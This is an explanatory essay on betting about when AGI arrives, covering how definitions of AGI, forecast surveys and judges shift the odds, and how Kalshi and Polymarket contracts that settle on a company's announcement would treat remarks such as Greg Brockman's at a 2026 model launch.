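# Betting on when AGI arrives: how the definition decides the winner, and how to write a bet that settles

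## What a bet on AGI timing consists of

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. People disagree about when it will arrive, and some bet money on their answer in private wagers, on forecasting sites and on prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not.

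"AGI" has no agreed meaning. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares three companies' definitions: Microsoft describes AI that matches human performance at all tasks, Google describes AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI describes systems that beat humans at most economically valuable work. A machine that drafts better contracts than any lawyer but cannot repair a boiler might meet Google's definition but not Microsoft's. Two people who bet on "AGI by 2030" may therefore both claim to have won.

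### The parts

Suppose Ann thinks AGI is close and Bob thinks it is not. Their bet needs a proposition, a deadline, stakes, evidence, a judge and a payment.

The proposition is the statement that will turn out true or false. The resolution criteria are the written rules that determine which facts make the bet pay out, and to whom. The deadline is the last day on which the event counts. The stakes are what each side could lose.

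The evidence is the publication, dataset or statement that the rules name for settling the bet, which traders call the resolution source. If it is one person's work, bettors can put pressure on that person. Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for The Times of Israel, wrote about an Iranian missile attack in March 2026, and Polymarket bettors demanded that he change his article because their bets depended on whether the missile had struck or Israel had intercepted it. One of them, with $900,000 at stake, threatened his life, according to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*.

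The judge compares the evidence with the criteria and announces a result. Ann and Bob can do this themselves or ask a friend, while a market uses staff or a voting procedure. Whoever tells a market what happened is called an oracle. Settlement follows, when the outcome is final and the winner can collect. The terms of payment specify who owes what, in which currency, and how soon.

### Odds and implied probability

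Ann bets Bob that AGI will arrive by a deadline. She stakes $100, he stakes $300, and the winner takes both stakes. If *p* is the chance of AGI by the deadline, Ann's average profit is *p* × $300 − (1 − *p*) × $100, which is zero when *p* is 25%. This break-even chance is called the bet's implied probability, and it equals Ann's stake divided by the whole pot, 100 / (100 + 300).

Neither of them has to believe it. If Ann puts the chance at 40%, she expects to gain 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100 = $60. If Bob puts it at 10%, he expects to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $300, which is also $60. An outsider who hears of the bet learns only that one of them was probably above 25% and the other below. (Even that ignores the years in which neither can spend the money, which change the odds that each will accept.)

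A prediction-market share is the same kind of bet with a payout of one dollar. A Yes share at $0.25 pays $1 if the event happens, so the buyer risks 25 cents to win 75. Ann could reproduce her bet with Bob by buying 400 of these shares, and Bob could reproduce his side by buying 400 No shares at $0.75. The exchange takes neither side. On Polymarket, one of the two largest exchanges, users trade against each other. According to Polymarket's *How are prices calculated*, the exchange creates new shares in pairs. When one person offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No, it turns their combined dollar into one share of each.

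Polymarket tells its users to read a price of $0.65 as roughly a 65% chance. That is a little loose, because the displayed figure is normally the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, and there may be nobody willing to trade at that price. For example, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is a market on how much Anthropic, an AI company, will be worth when its shares go public. It showed 65.5% for the bracket from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, while a Yes share cost 68.3 cents and a No share 37.3 cents. One Yes share and one No share are together always worth a dollar, so the No price means that somebody was bidding 62.7 cents for Yes, and 65.5 is halfway between 62.7 and 68.3. Buying Yes made sense for someone who put the chance above 68.3%, buying No made sense for someone who put it below 62.7%, and anyone in between had no reason to buy either.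 When the gap between the best offers to buy and sell exceeds 10 cents, Polymarket shows the last traded price instead.

### A deadline or a date

"Will AGI arrive by the end of 2030?" is a yes/no question with a deadline, whereas a careful forecaster answers "When will AGI arrive?" by spreading probability across different years. People usually summarize that spread by its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median leaves out how the probability is distributed around it. Two forecasters can share a median of 2036 while one gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and the other gives it 35%, and they would take opposite sides of a bet at Ann and Bob's odds.

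Asking yes/no questions with different deadlines recovers some of the spread in a person's forecast. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 25% chance by the end of 2030 is giving it a 15% chance of arriving in 2029 or 2030.

A bet with a deadline ends on that day at the latest. Yes can win early, and No wins if the event hasn't happened by then. A question about a date stays open until the event happens, which may be never, so it needs an extra rule for that case. A deadline is better for testing a belief. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two standard defences that forecasters use when their predictions seem to have failed, which are that the event nearly happened or that it will happen eventually. With a written deadline, someone who bet on Yes loses even if the event happens later.

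### Private wagers, forecasting sites and cash markets

A private wager can have any terms that two people will accept, including a judge they both know. But it reveals little beyond their two opinions, and the winner has to rely on the loser being willing to pay.

Metaculus and Manifold are forecasting sites without cash stakes. Metaculus users submit probabilities or dates and build up a score, while Manifold users trade as on an exchange, but with play money. A score can encourage honest forecasts much as a stake does. In the tournament that Tetlock and colleagues describe, the organisers used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Forecasters get the lowest average penalty by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a 25% forecast incurs a penalty of 0.0625 if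 the event fails to happen and 0.5625 if it happens, so someone who believes 25% expects an average penalty of 0.1875 for saying so and 0.21 for saying 10%.

Kalshi and Polymarket are cash markets, where strangers trade on standard terms. Both have grown quickly. Monthly trading on prediction markets rose from $1.2 billion in early 2025 to above $20 billion in January 2026, according to figures from the research firm TRM Labs cited in The Nation. AGI accounts for a tiny part of this. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Both exchanges have listed AGI contracts that settle on a company's announcement. If such a contract is badly worded, the thousands of strangers who hold the same share can't renegotiate it halfway through, as Ann and Bob could with a private bet.

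### Why people bet

Some people bet to find out whether they, or their opponents, mean what they say. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can stand for a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, so a forecast in those words is very hard to prove wrong. They propose "reputational bets", in which rival camps agree beforehand which result would count against them. AGI timing looks like a good subject for such a bet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, because people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. Fixing the wording of a bet removes the disagreement over definitions and leaves the disagreement worth betting on.

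The tournament behind Tetlock's argument had more than 200 questions, and he and his colleagues expect the pressure on losers to build over repeated rounds. But a bet on "AGI by 2030" has only one round, so the loser can blame bad luck.

Other people bet to hedge. A translator who fears that AGI will take her income could buy Yes shares as insurance, and might sensibly pay 30 cents a share even if she believes the chance is 25%. The insurance works only if the contract pays out when she loses her work. If it pays out only after a company uses the word "AGI", she may lose her clients and receive nothing. Her purchase also pushes the price up for a reason unrelated to how likely she thinks AGI is.

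The remaining motive, held mostly by the people who run and read these markets, is to get a public forecast. *Mantic Monday* gives an example from outside AI. During the protests in Iran, a market with about $6 million in it put the chance that Ayatollah Khamenei would be out by the end of the month at 20%, which helped a distant reader judge how serious the protests were. The column also acknowledges that most news sources did not cite such markets, and that officials who saw the number might not have acted differently.

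### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts use a "clarity test" to check whether a question is clear enough to answer. *Decision Analysis* (Howard, 1988) recommends it as a way to be sure that people know what they are talking about, whatever they then say about it. A bet passes the test if a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and instrument, but has no judgement to offer, could say who won without asking what the parties meant.

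The proposition "AGI by 2030" fails this test. The date is ambiguous, since "by 2030" might mean before 2030 begins or before it ends, and a year matters in a field that changes month by month. If Ann and Bob settle on 31 December 2030, the clairvoyant can list every AI system's score on every test up to that day, every job that a company has automated, every wage and every profit. But the clairvoyant still can't name a winner until somebody decides which of these facts make a system an AGI, because that decision takes judgement that the clairvoyant lacks.

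The launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how such a failure could happen. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said future observers may look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. Business Standard compared the launch results with OpenAI's definition of AGI. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a test of unfamiliar puzzles on which Astra had done very well, said the result was not proof of AGI. If Ann and Bob had bet on "AGI by October 2026", each could have cited some of these facts.

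This kind of vagueness has already caused a dispute in cash markets on a simpler subject. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders put about $57 million through contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform". She danced and mouthed lyrics in the background of the half-time show, without a microphone. *It's Not On The House* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, reports that Polymarket counted her presence as a performance and paid Yes. Kalshi's stricter rule excluded dancing without singing or playing, but Kalshi could not tell whether she had sung. It stopped trading and settled at the last price, $0.26 per Yes share and $0.74 per No share. One trader who had backed Yes then complained to the federal regulator and asked for about $3,700.

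The two exchanges had different problems. "Perform" without further rules fails the clairvoyant test. Kalshi's rule came much closer to passing, because a clairvoyant would know whether Cardi B sang, but Kalshi had no such knowledge. A workable bet has to pass the test and also depend on facts that an ordinary judge can find out.

In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that questions which anyone can resolve rigorously "have to be micro", although the debates people care about are large. He proposed asking clusters of small questions to address this. A single question such as "Will a named model score 90% on a named test by a named day?" is easy to resolve, but the answer may not tell us much about AGI.

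### OpenAI's definition, word by word

The natural definition to borrow is the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is more specific than the term alone, but it still fails the test because almost every word in it needs a rule.

| Words | What a rule would have to fix |
|---|---|
| highly autonomous | How much help a person may give: only the goal, or also corrections along the way |
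| systems | One model for everything, or a different specialist system for each job |
| outperform | Better, cheaper or faster; on average, or nearly every time |
| humans | The average adult, the typical worker in that job, or the best one; with AI tools or without |
| most | More than half of what: occupations, hours or wages |
| economically valuable | Paid work only, or also unpaid care; at which year's prices |
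| work | Desk work alone or physical work too; whole jobs or separate tasks |

Even "most" is ambiguous, because it can refer to occupations, workers or wages. Suppose AI beats people at six of an economy's ten occupations, and those six employ 40% of the workers and pay 55% of the wages. AI has then reached "most" by occupations and by wages but not by number of workers, so Ann and Bob can each claim to have won by choosing a different measure.

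The word "humans" is just as ambiguous. *Pathways to AGI* notes the enormous range of ability within any group of people, and a system could outperform the average paralegal years before it outperforms a good one. As for "work", the rival definition in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately leaves out physical abilities such as motor skills. OpenAI's sentence has no such exemption, so Bob could refuse to concede until AI can also do physical jobs such as plumbing.

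AI itself may change what counts as "economically valuable." If machines do a task for almost nothing, its price falls, and the task counts for less in any measure that weights work by current prices. The work at which humans still lead then makes up more of the total, so AI can seem stuck short of "most" even as it improves. A bet can avoid this by fixing the list of occupations and their weights at the date of signing.

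Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, grades AGI definitions by how well independent judges could use them to reach a verdict, which a bet also requires. The paper rates the charter's definition "partial" on all five criteria: whether it can become a test, breadth, autonomy, the comparison with humans, and stability over time. Its main criticism is that the definition doesn't specify which occupations count, or at what quality, cost and level of supervision. These are one author's grades, and nobody has yet checked them by scoring the same definitions independently. The reason given for the autonomy grade also seems wrong. Aguilera Briones marks the definition down for not stating its position on autonomy, but it begins with the words "highly autonomous", and the problem is that it gives no measure of "highly".

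The sentence also doesn't specify the stage at which a system counts as AGI. A model might be able to do most jobs in laboratory tests years before employers use it. Ann would want to use the laboratory date, and Bob the date of adoption. Aguilera Briones observes that such ability is hard to establish without deployment.

OpenAI has not filled in the rules since. *Our principles*, by the company's chief executive (Altman, 2026), repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI, and it says that OpenAI's operating principles may change. Anyone who wants to bet on "AGI as OpenAI defines it" should copy the defining sentence into the contract, with the date they copied it.

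## How the choice of definition moves the date and the winner

Between December 2024 and July 2026, three groups of forecasters answered questions about AGI or something close to it. The dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving range from 2028 to 2098.

Metaculus users answered two of these questions. The one about "weakly general AI" uses a list of tests, and the one about the "first general AI system" uses a harder list that includes a physical task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human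 labour.

The remaining dates come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the dates from that round.

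| What has to arrive | Who answered, and when | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, December 2024, as Portfolio reports | 2042 |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Its expert panel, April and May 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
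| Full automation of labor | AI researchers, December 2024, as Portfolio reports | 2098 |

The 2050 date needs an adjustment before anyone bets on it. The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the middle of the forecast only for the cases in which it does. Half of 80% is 40%, so a Yes share in "AGI by 2050" would be worth about 40 cents to this expert. The conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, which makes AGI by 2065 a 60% chance, and even odds fall somewhere in the late 2050s. (This treats medians from separate questions as one person's forecast, so it is only approximate.)

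### Separating the definition from the forecaster

The rows of the table differ in who answered as well as in what they were forecasting, and people can disagree widely about a single question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of the American adults and 91% of the Anthropic staff it surveyed expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The definition can't explain that gap unless the two groups understood "Nobel-level" differently.

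In the same survey, over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. This result is harder to interpret because each person was thinking about their own job, so a programmer and a nurse were in effect forecasting different events.

The AI Impacts surveys come closer to isolating the effect of the wording, because they put different questions to random subsets of one population. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence used 1,714 answers, and the forecast for full automation of labor used 774. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants got one question and others got the other. Because they were assigned at random, the two groups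 should have held similar views on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the questions.

The combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. It gave a 10% chance of them by 2027 and 2037 respectively, a gap of only 10 years. In the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away and full automation 122 years away, a gap of 77 years. In the latest round the gap was 56 years.

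*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the raw answers from 2023, which are easier to translate into bets. Among researchers asked for a probability within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for high-level machine intelligence and 2% for full automation, so a Yes share would be worth 30 cents under one wording and 2 cents under the other. Researchers who answered the same question about high-level machine intelligence differed by even more, from 4% at the 15th percentile to 75% at the 85th.

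The form of the question also changes the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents to give probabilities for set years and the other half to give years for set probabilities. The first group's answers put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. The researchers don't know which form is more accurate. A bet with a deadline resembles the first form, which produces later dates, so someone who prices the bet using a survey's median year may be paying too much for Yes.

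*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. These forecasts are old, but the comparison is still useful because raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the expected wait. The choice of forecasters also mattered, since people at the conference on human-level AI expected all of these events sooner than people at the other two.

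The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave even odds that by 2030 AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The panel's date for AGI is two decades later, mostly because its definition of AGI covers every desk job rather than software alone.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute acknowledges that recent results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. The experts had predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 on a hard programming test, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That is a reason to expect AI to master every occupation earlier than the panel's date of 2050, though a programming score is weak evidence of how much earlier.

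The AI Impacts figures have weaknesses too. According to Portfolio, 10% of the people invited to the latest survey replied, their answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

### Nested and combined criteria

Some of these differences follow from logic alone. If definition B requires everything definition A requires and more, B can't be met before A, so for any deadline the chance of B is at most the chance of A. Someone who gives "AI can do 90% of paid tasks by 2040" a 30% chance can't consistently give "AI can do 99% of paid tasks by 2040" a 35% chance. If they offer bets at both prices, an opponent can buy Yes on the 90% threshold for 30 cents and No on the 99% threshold for 65 cents, spending 95 cents for a payout of at least a dollar whatever happens.

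Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents obeyed this rule, but the AI Impacts respondents seem to have broken it, at least as a group. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the AI Impacts surveys put it more than half a century later.

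Grace and colleagues call this surprising and say they don't know the cause, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about full automation came after others on truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and working through real jobs may have made people more cautious. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have been forecasting when employers would adopt the machines.

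The instructions for both questions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues overlook this in their review of AGI forecasting, where they describe full automation as something that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists with time to check can make this mistake, so could a judge who has to interpret a similar clause in 2035, and somebody would lose the bet because of it.

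Meeting one of the definitions people bet on usually doesn't guarantee meeting another. The harder Metaculus list isn't just the easier one with extra tests, so its date is likely to be later, but not guaranteed to be. High-level machine intelligence covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI leaves out physical work and may cost five times as much as people. Those two requirements make high-level machine intelligence harder to reach, yet its date in the table is earlier. The institute's definition is stricter in other ways, since the system must be on sale and beat the 90th percentile. But the order of the dates suggests that the two groups of forecasters would disagree even if they shared a definition.

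The institute's page also contains two definitions. The main text requires AI to outperform the 90th percentile in every occupation, while a footnote requires it to outperform "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". A system that beats nine out of ten lawyers, and does as well in every other desk job, could satisfy the main text while the best lawyers still beat it. If a contract referred to "the institute's definition", the parties would be left to argue over which one they meant.

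Contracts often combine several criteria, and the payout date then depends on how many must be met. Suppose AI passes an exam in 2027, a programming test in 2028 and a robotics test in 2035. A contract that requires any one of these pays in 2027, one that requires two pays in 2028, and one that requires all three pays in 2035. If all three are required, passing the exam a year earlier would not change the date, so the bettor only needs to forecast the robotics test.

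The probability of winning can also change a lot depending on whether the definition requires AI to pass all of its tests or only one. If AI has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by the deadline, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, and the chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 99.8%. If a single advance would let AI pass all four, both chances are 80%. AI tests probably fall between these cases, because the same improvements in a model tend to help with many of them.

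### The price of an ambiguous bet

A definition can also fail to settle the matter at all. To price such a bet, divide the future into three: cases where everyone would agree that AGI has arrived, cases where everyone would agree that it hasn't, and cases where people would dispute it. The chance that Yes wins is then

P(Yes) = P(clear yes) + P(disputed) × P(judge says yes if disputed)

Suppose that Ann and Bob agree about the technology. They both expect a 20% chance of a clear yes by their deadline, a 50% chance of a dispute and a 30% chance of a clear no. Ann thinks the judge is generous and will say yes in 80% of disputes. Bob thinks the judge is strict and will say yes in 20%. Ann therefore puts the total chance of a yes ruling at 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%, while Bob puts it at 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 30%.

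They could now bet at 45%, with each expecting to make 15 cents per dollar of payout. They disagree only about the judge, though an onlooker would conclude that Ann is optimistic about AI and Bob is sceptical. In general, the gap between two such prices is the chance of a dispute multiplied by the difference between the probabilities the two bettors give to the judge ruling yes. Here that is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percentage points.

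Two people can also disagree about AI and still have no reason to bet with each other. One might expect a 20% chance of a clear yes and a 50% chance of a dispute, with a judge who says yes in half of disputes. The other might expect a 40% chance of a clear yes and a 25% chance of a dispute, with a judge who says yes in a fifth of disputes. Both would put the chance that the bet settles as yes at 45%.

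Ann and Bob could agree to return the stakes whenever there is a dispute. Only the clear cases would then count, and the break-even price would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 40%, for both of them, so they would no longer disagree or have a reason to bet. Half the time, the bet would also end without a winner, and they might still need a judge to decide whether the case is really in dispute.

One indication of how large the disputed share is in practice comes from a poll that Cybernews held from 1 to 9 October 2026, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* summarises. The poll gave 103 AI researchers the same definition of AGI, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years,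 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

The sample is small, and some respondents may know the newest systems better than others. But they disagreed about whether AGI exists today, which requires no forecasting. If Ann and Bob had bet on AGI by October 2026 under that definition and picked one of these researchers at random as the judge, Ann would have had about a 22% chance of winning, but she would have lost if the whole group had decided by majority vote.

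The Forecasting Research Institute's question has this problem. The institute asked for the chance that more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the 80% figure is a forecast of the panel's opinion. A panelist who expects AGI by 2060 but thinks colleagues will be slow to acknowledge it should give a later date.

This kind of forecast predicts what panelists will say, and readers can easily mistake it for a forecast about the technology itself. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that presented the panel, records a correction that the institute made after readers objected. The institute's report had given a result about "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as an ordinary probability. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The difference matters to a bettor because, if everyone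 were sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, a bet that a majority would choose it would be worth nothing.

### How a bet becomes one-sided

A bet with a demanding definition can be fair, because the odds can compensate for the difficulty. It can be unfair if people agree on the odds for a loose idea of AGI and one of them writes the definition afterwards.

Say Ann and Bob agree that "AI able to do all human work within 20 years" has a 15% chance, and Ann stakes $60 of a $400 pot on it happening. If Ann drafts the bet, she can write "every task". The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave that a 30% chance, which would make her side of the bet worth $120. If Bob drafts it, he can write "every occupation", which the median researcher gave a 2% chance, and her side would be worth $8. Both phrases are reasonable readings of what they agreed, so neither of them has to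 be dishonest. They should agree on the wording before they set the odds.

People who have both dates tend to report just one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for high-level machine intelligence or full automation. Six gave only the first, and one gave both. He worries that readers will pick whichever result fits what they already think. His solution is to treat the two questions as versions of one and combine the answers, which gives a median of 2073. He has only moderate confidence in this approach. It may be sensible for a headline, but a bettor can't use it because no contract can settle on an average of two definitions.

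A drafter should be uneasy if an opponent accepts a vague draft without questions. Each side will sign only if the bet looks good under its own reading of the terms, so quick agreement may mean the two sides have read them differently.

The two sides' reading of the wording can also shift after they sign. As the deadline approaches, Ann will notice what the new systems can do and Bob will notice what they still get wrong. The losing side also has an incentive to dispute a clear case. Suppose Bob ends up contesting half of the cases both had expected to be a clear yes, and Ann contests half of those both had expected to be a clear no. The chance of a clear yes falls from 20% to 10%, and the chance of a dispute rises from 50% to 75%. If their opinions of the judge stay the same, Ann's price is now 70% and Bob's is 25%. Without any change in AI, the gap between their prices has grown from 30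 points to 45.

### Are vague bets harmless between friends?

A detailed definition matters more for strangers betting large sums than for friends, who can often agree on "AGI by 2030" and sort out the details later. Friends often share a standard without writing it down. If they also expect the judge to treat disputes the same way, the formula gives them the same price for the same view of the technology. Writing a long contract for a $50 bet would take more time than it's worth, and if they can't agree on who won, they can split the money.

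But it's risky to assume that two people share a standard for AGI, when published AI researchers with the definition in front of them can't agree on whether it exists. Friendship doesn't make the result of a dispute more informative either, because without an outside judge, the person who cares less about the money or is more tired of arguing will probably concede. On the 20/50/30 split, there is a 50% chance that the bet ends this way.

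The harm is slight if the bet is only for fun. It is greater if either bettor plans to cite the bet as proof that they were right about AI, or if other people read its odds as a forecast, as they often do when well-known people bet in public.

Before betting, friends can check for this problem in a few minutes by each writing down the chance of a clear yes, the chance of a dispute, and the chance that a judge would say yes in a dispute. If they differ on the chance of a clear yes, they disagree about AI and have something to bet on. If they differ only on what the judge would say, they should rewrite the proposition, and they may well find that they no longer want to bet.

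## Bets that settle on a company's announcement

Ann and Bob could avoid defining the term by betting on whether a company will announce that it has built AGI. Their judge would read a public statement instead of testing a machine. The AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket work this way, so a trader who buys one needs to know exactly what counts as an announcement.

### Three contracts

One of Kalshi's contracts concerns only OpenAI. *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), the register of the American derivatives regulator, the CFTC, lists it as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" and dates it to 5 January 2024. Users of the crypto wallet Solflare can trade the contract on a page titled *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which leaves out the word "claim". Yes still wins only "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", and separate shares cover earlier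 deadlines. Someone who sees only the page's title and a price of 44% for "before 2030" could easily mistake the price for a forecast of when OpenAI will achieve AGI.

Kalshi's other contract covers every company and has a much stricter rule on wording. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and four weaker phrases don't qualify.

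Polymarket's contract depends on an announcement by OpenAI, which "an official representative" can make. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rule in full.

| | Kalshi on OpenAI | Kalshi on any company | Polymarket on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to announce it | OpenAI | Any publicly traded company, or a private one that at least two of the named sources have covered | OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" |
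| What they have to announce | That they "have attained AGI" | That the company "has achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI | That OpenAI "has created" an AGI |
| Wording that doesn't count | No list | "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" | No list |
| Last day | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2026 |
| Evidence | OpenAI | The company, filings with the American securities regulator, and 19 news organisations | Official information from OpenAI, and also "a consensus of credible reporting" |

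None of these rules defines AGI. If a company announced AGI under a definition that nobody else accepts, Yes would still win.

So it matters which companies count. Kalshi's requirement of coverage by two sources stops a trader from registering a firm just to have it declare AGI. As written, though, the requirement seems to apply only to private companies. A tiny listed company could announce AGI to get attention, and Kalshi would have to pay Yes or find a reason not to treat the statement as official.

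Polymarket has used the same wording for three years. The rules in Struct's *will openai announce it has achieved agi in 2024* and *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025* differ from the 2026 version only in the year. In the last trades Struct lists for 2025, a Yes share cost a tenth of a cent. Little happened in those years to test the phrase "official representative", and Polymarket never defined it.

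### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" and "For me personally, I do think we're there." The company's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI. Whether Yes won a bet on OpenAI announcing AGI depends on whether Brockman's remarks count as a company announcement.

Brockman is OpenAI's president, and a company's president is an official representative in any ordinary sense. This favors Ann, who holds Yes on Polymarket. But Brockman said "for me personally", and Bob can reply that a representative who speaks for himself isn't representing anyone. Ann could answer that the rule requires an official representative to make the announcement but doesn't require him to make it in his official role. Her position is weaker under Kalshi's two contracts, because one mentions only OpenAI,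 not its representatives, and the other requires the company to announce AGI "officially".

Other drafters have dealt with this problem in a sentence. Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* counted a claim by "a top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman". By contrast, the rules of a market on the release of GPT-5 exclude unofficial statements and interviews by employees or board members, even Altman. Those rules, apparently Polymarket's, appear on Manifold's *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?* Ann could argue that Polymarket knew how to exclude interviews and chose not to in its AGI contract. The argument is fair but weak, since whoever drafted the AGI rule may not have thought of excluding them.

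"Welcome to the AGI era" doesn't state that anyone has built an AGI. "I do think we're there" is closer, but the meaning of "there" depends on what came before it, and "I do think" marks the sentence as an opinion. Kalshi's any-company contract doesn't pay on either sentence, because neither uses one of the four verbs in its rule together with "AGI". Kalshi's OpenAI contract has no list of verbs, so its judge could accept a paraphrase of "have attained AGI", but would still have to count an opinion as an announcement.

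When Brockman said "we", he might have meant OpenAI, the AI industry or humanity. OpenAI is the natural reading, because he was launching his own company's model. An earlier remark by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, is less clear. In an interview released on 22 March 2026, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Huang used the right verb and noun, but he may well have meant the whole industry, since Nvidia mainly supplies the chips on which other companies build AI.

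Huang was also answering a question that defined AGI in a peculiar way. Fridman had described it as a system that could essentially do Huang's job, including starting and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last forever, then put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". If a contract settles on an announcement and doesn't define AGI, the judge has no reason to consider Fridman's definition or Huang's caveats.

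Kalshi's any-company contract was trading on 28 March, six days after the interview came out, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026). The contract counts only announcements made after it was issued. If Kalshi issued it during those six days, Huang's remark came too early to count. If it was already open, Kalshi evidently didn't treat a remark on a podcast as an official announcement by Nvidia, because the contract was still trading in about June.

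Kalshi verifies its OpenAI contract "from OpenAI", which could mean the company's website or anything its officers say in public. The broader reading has some support in *Will GPT-4.5 be released by &lt;date&gt;?* (2024), a contract Kalshi wrote in the same month. Its terms are based on "press releases and communications from OpenAI", and a president's remarks about a launch could count as a communication. For the any-company contract, news reports can establish that Brockman said the words, but they can't substitute for a claim he didn't make.

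Polymarket uses official information as its primary source, but will also use a consensus of credible reporting. Suppose most newspapers report that OpenAI has declared AGI, but OpenAI's own pages don't say so. The word "primary" favours the company's pages, but the rule has no procedure for a conflict. ClearMarket gives the contract a C for clarity, partly for this reason.

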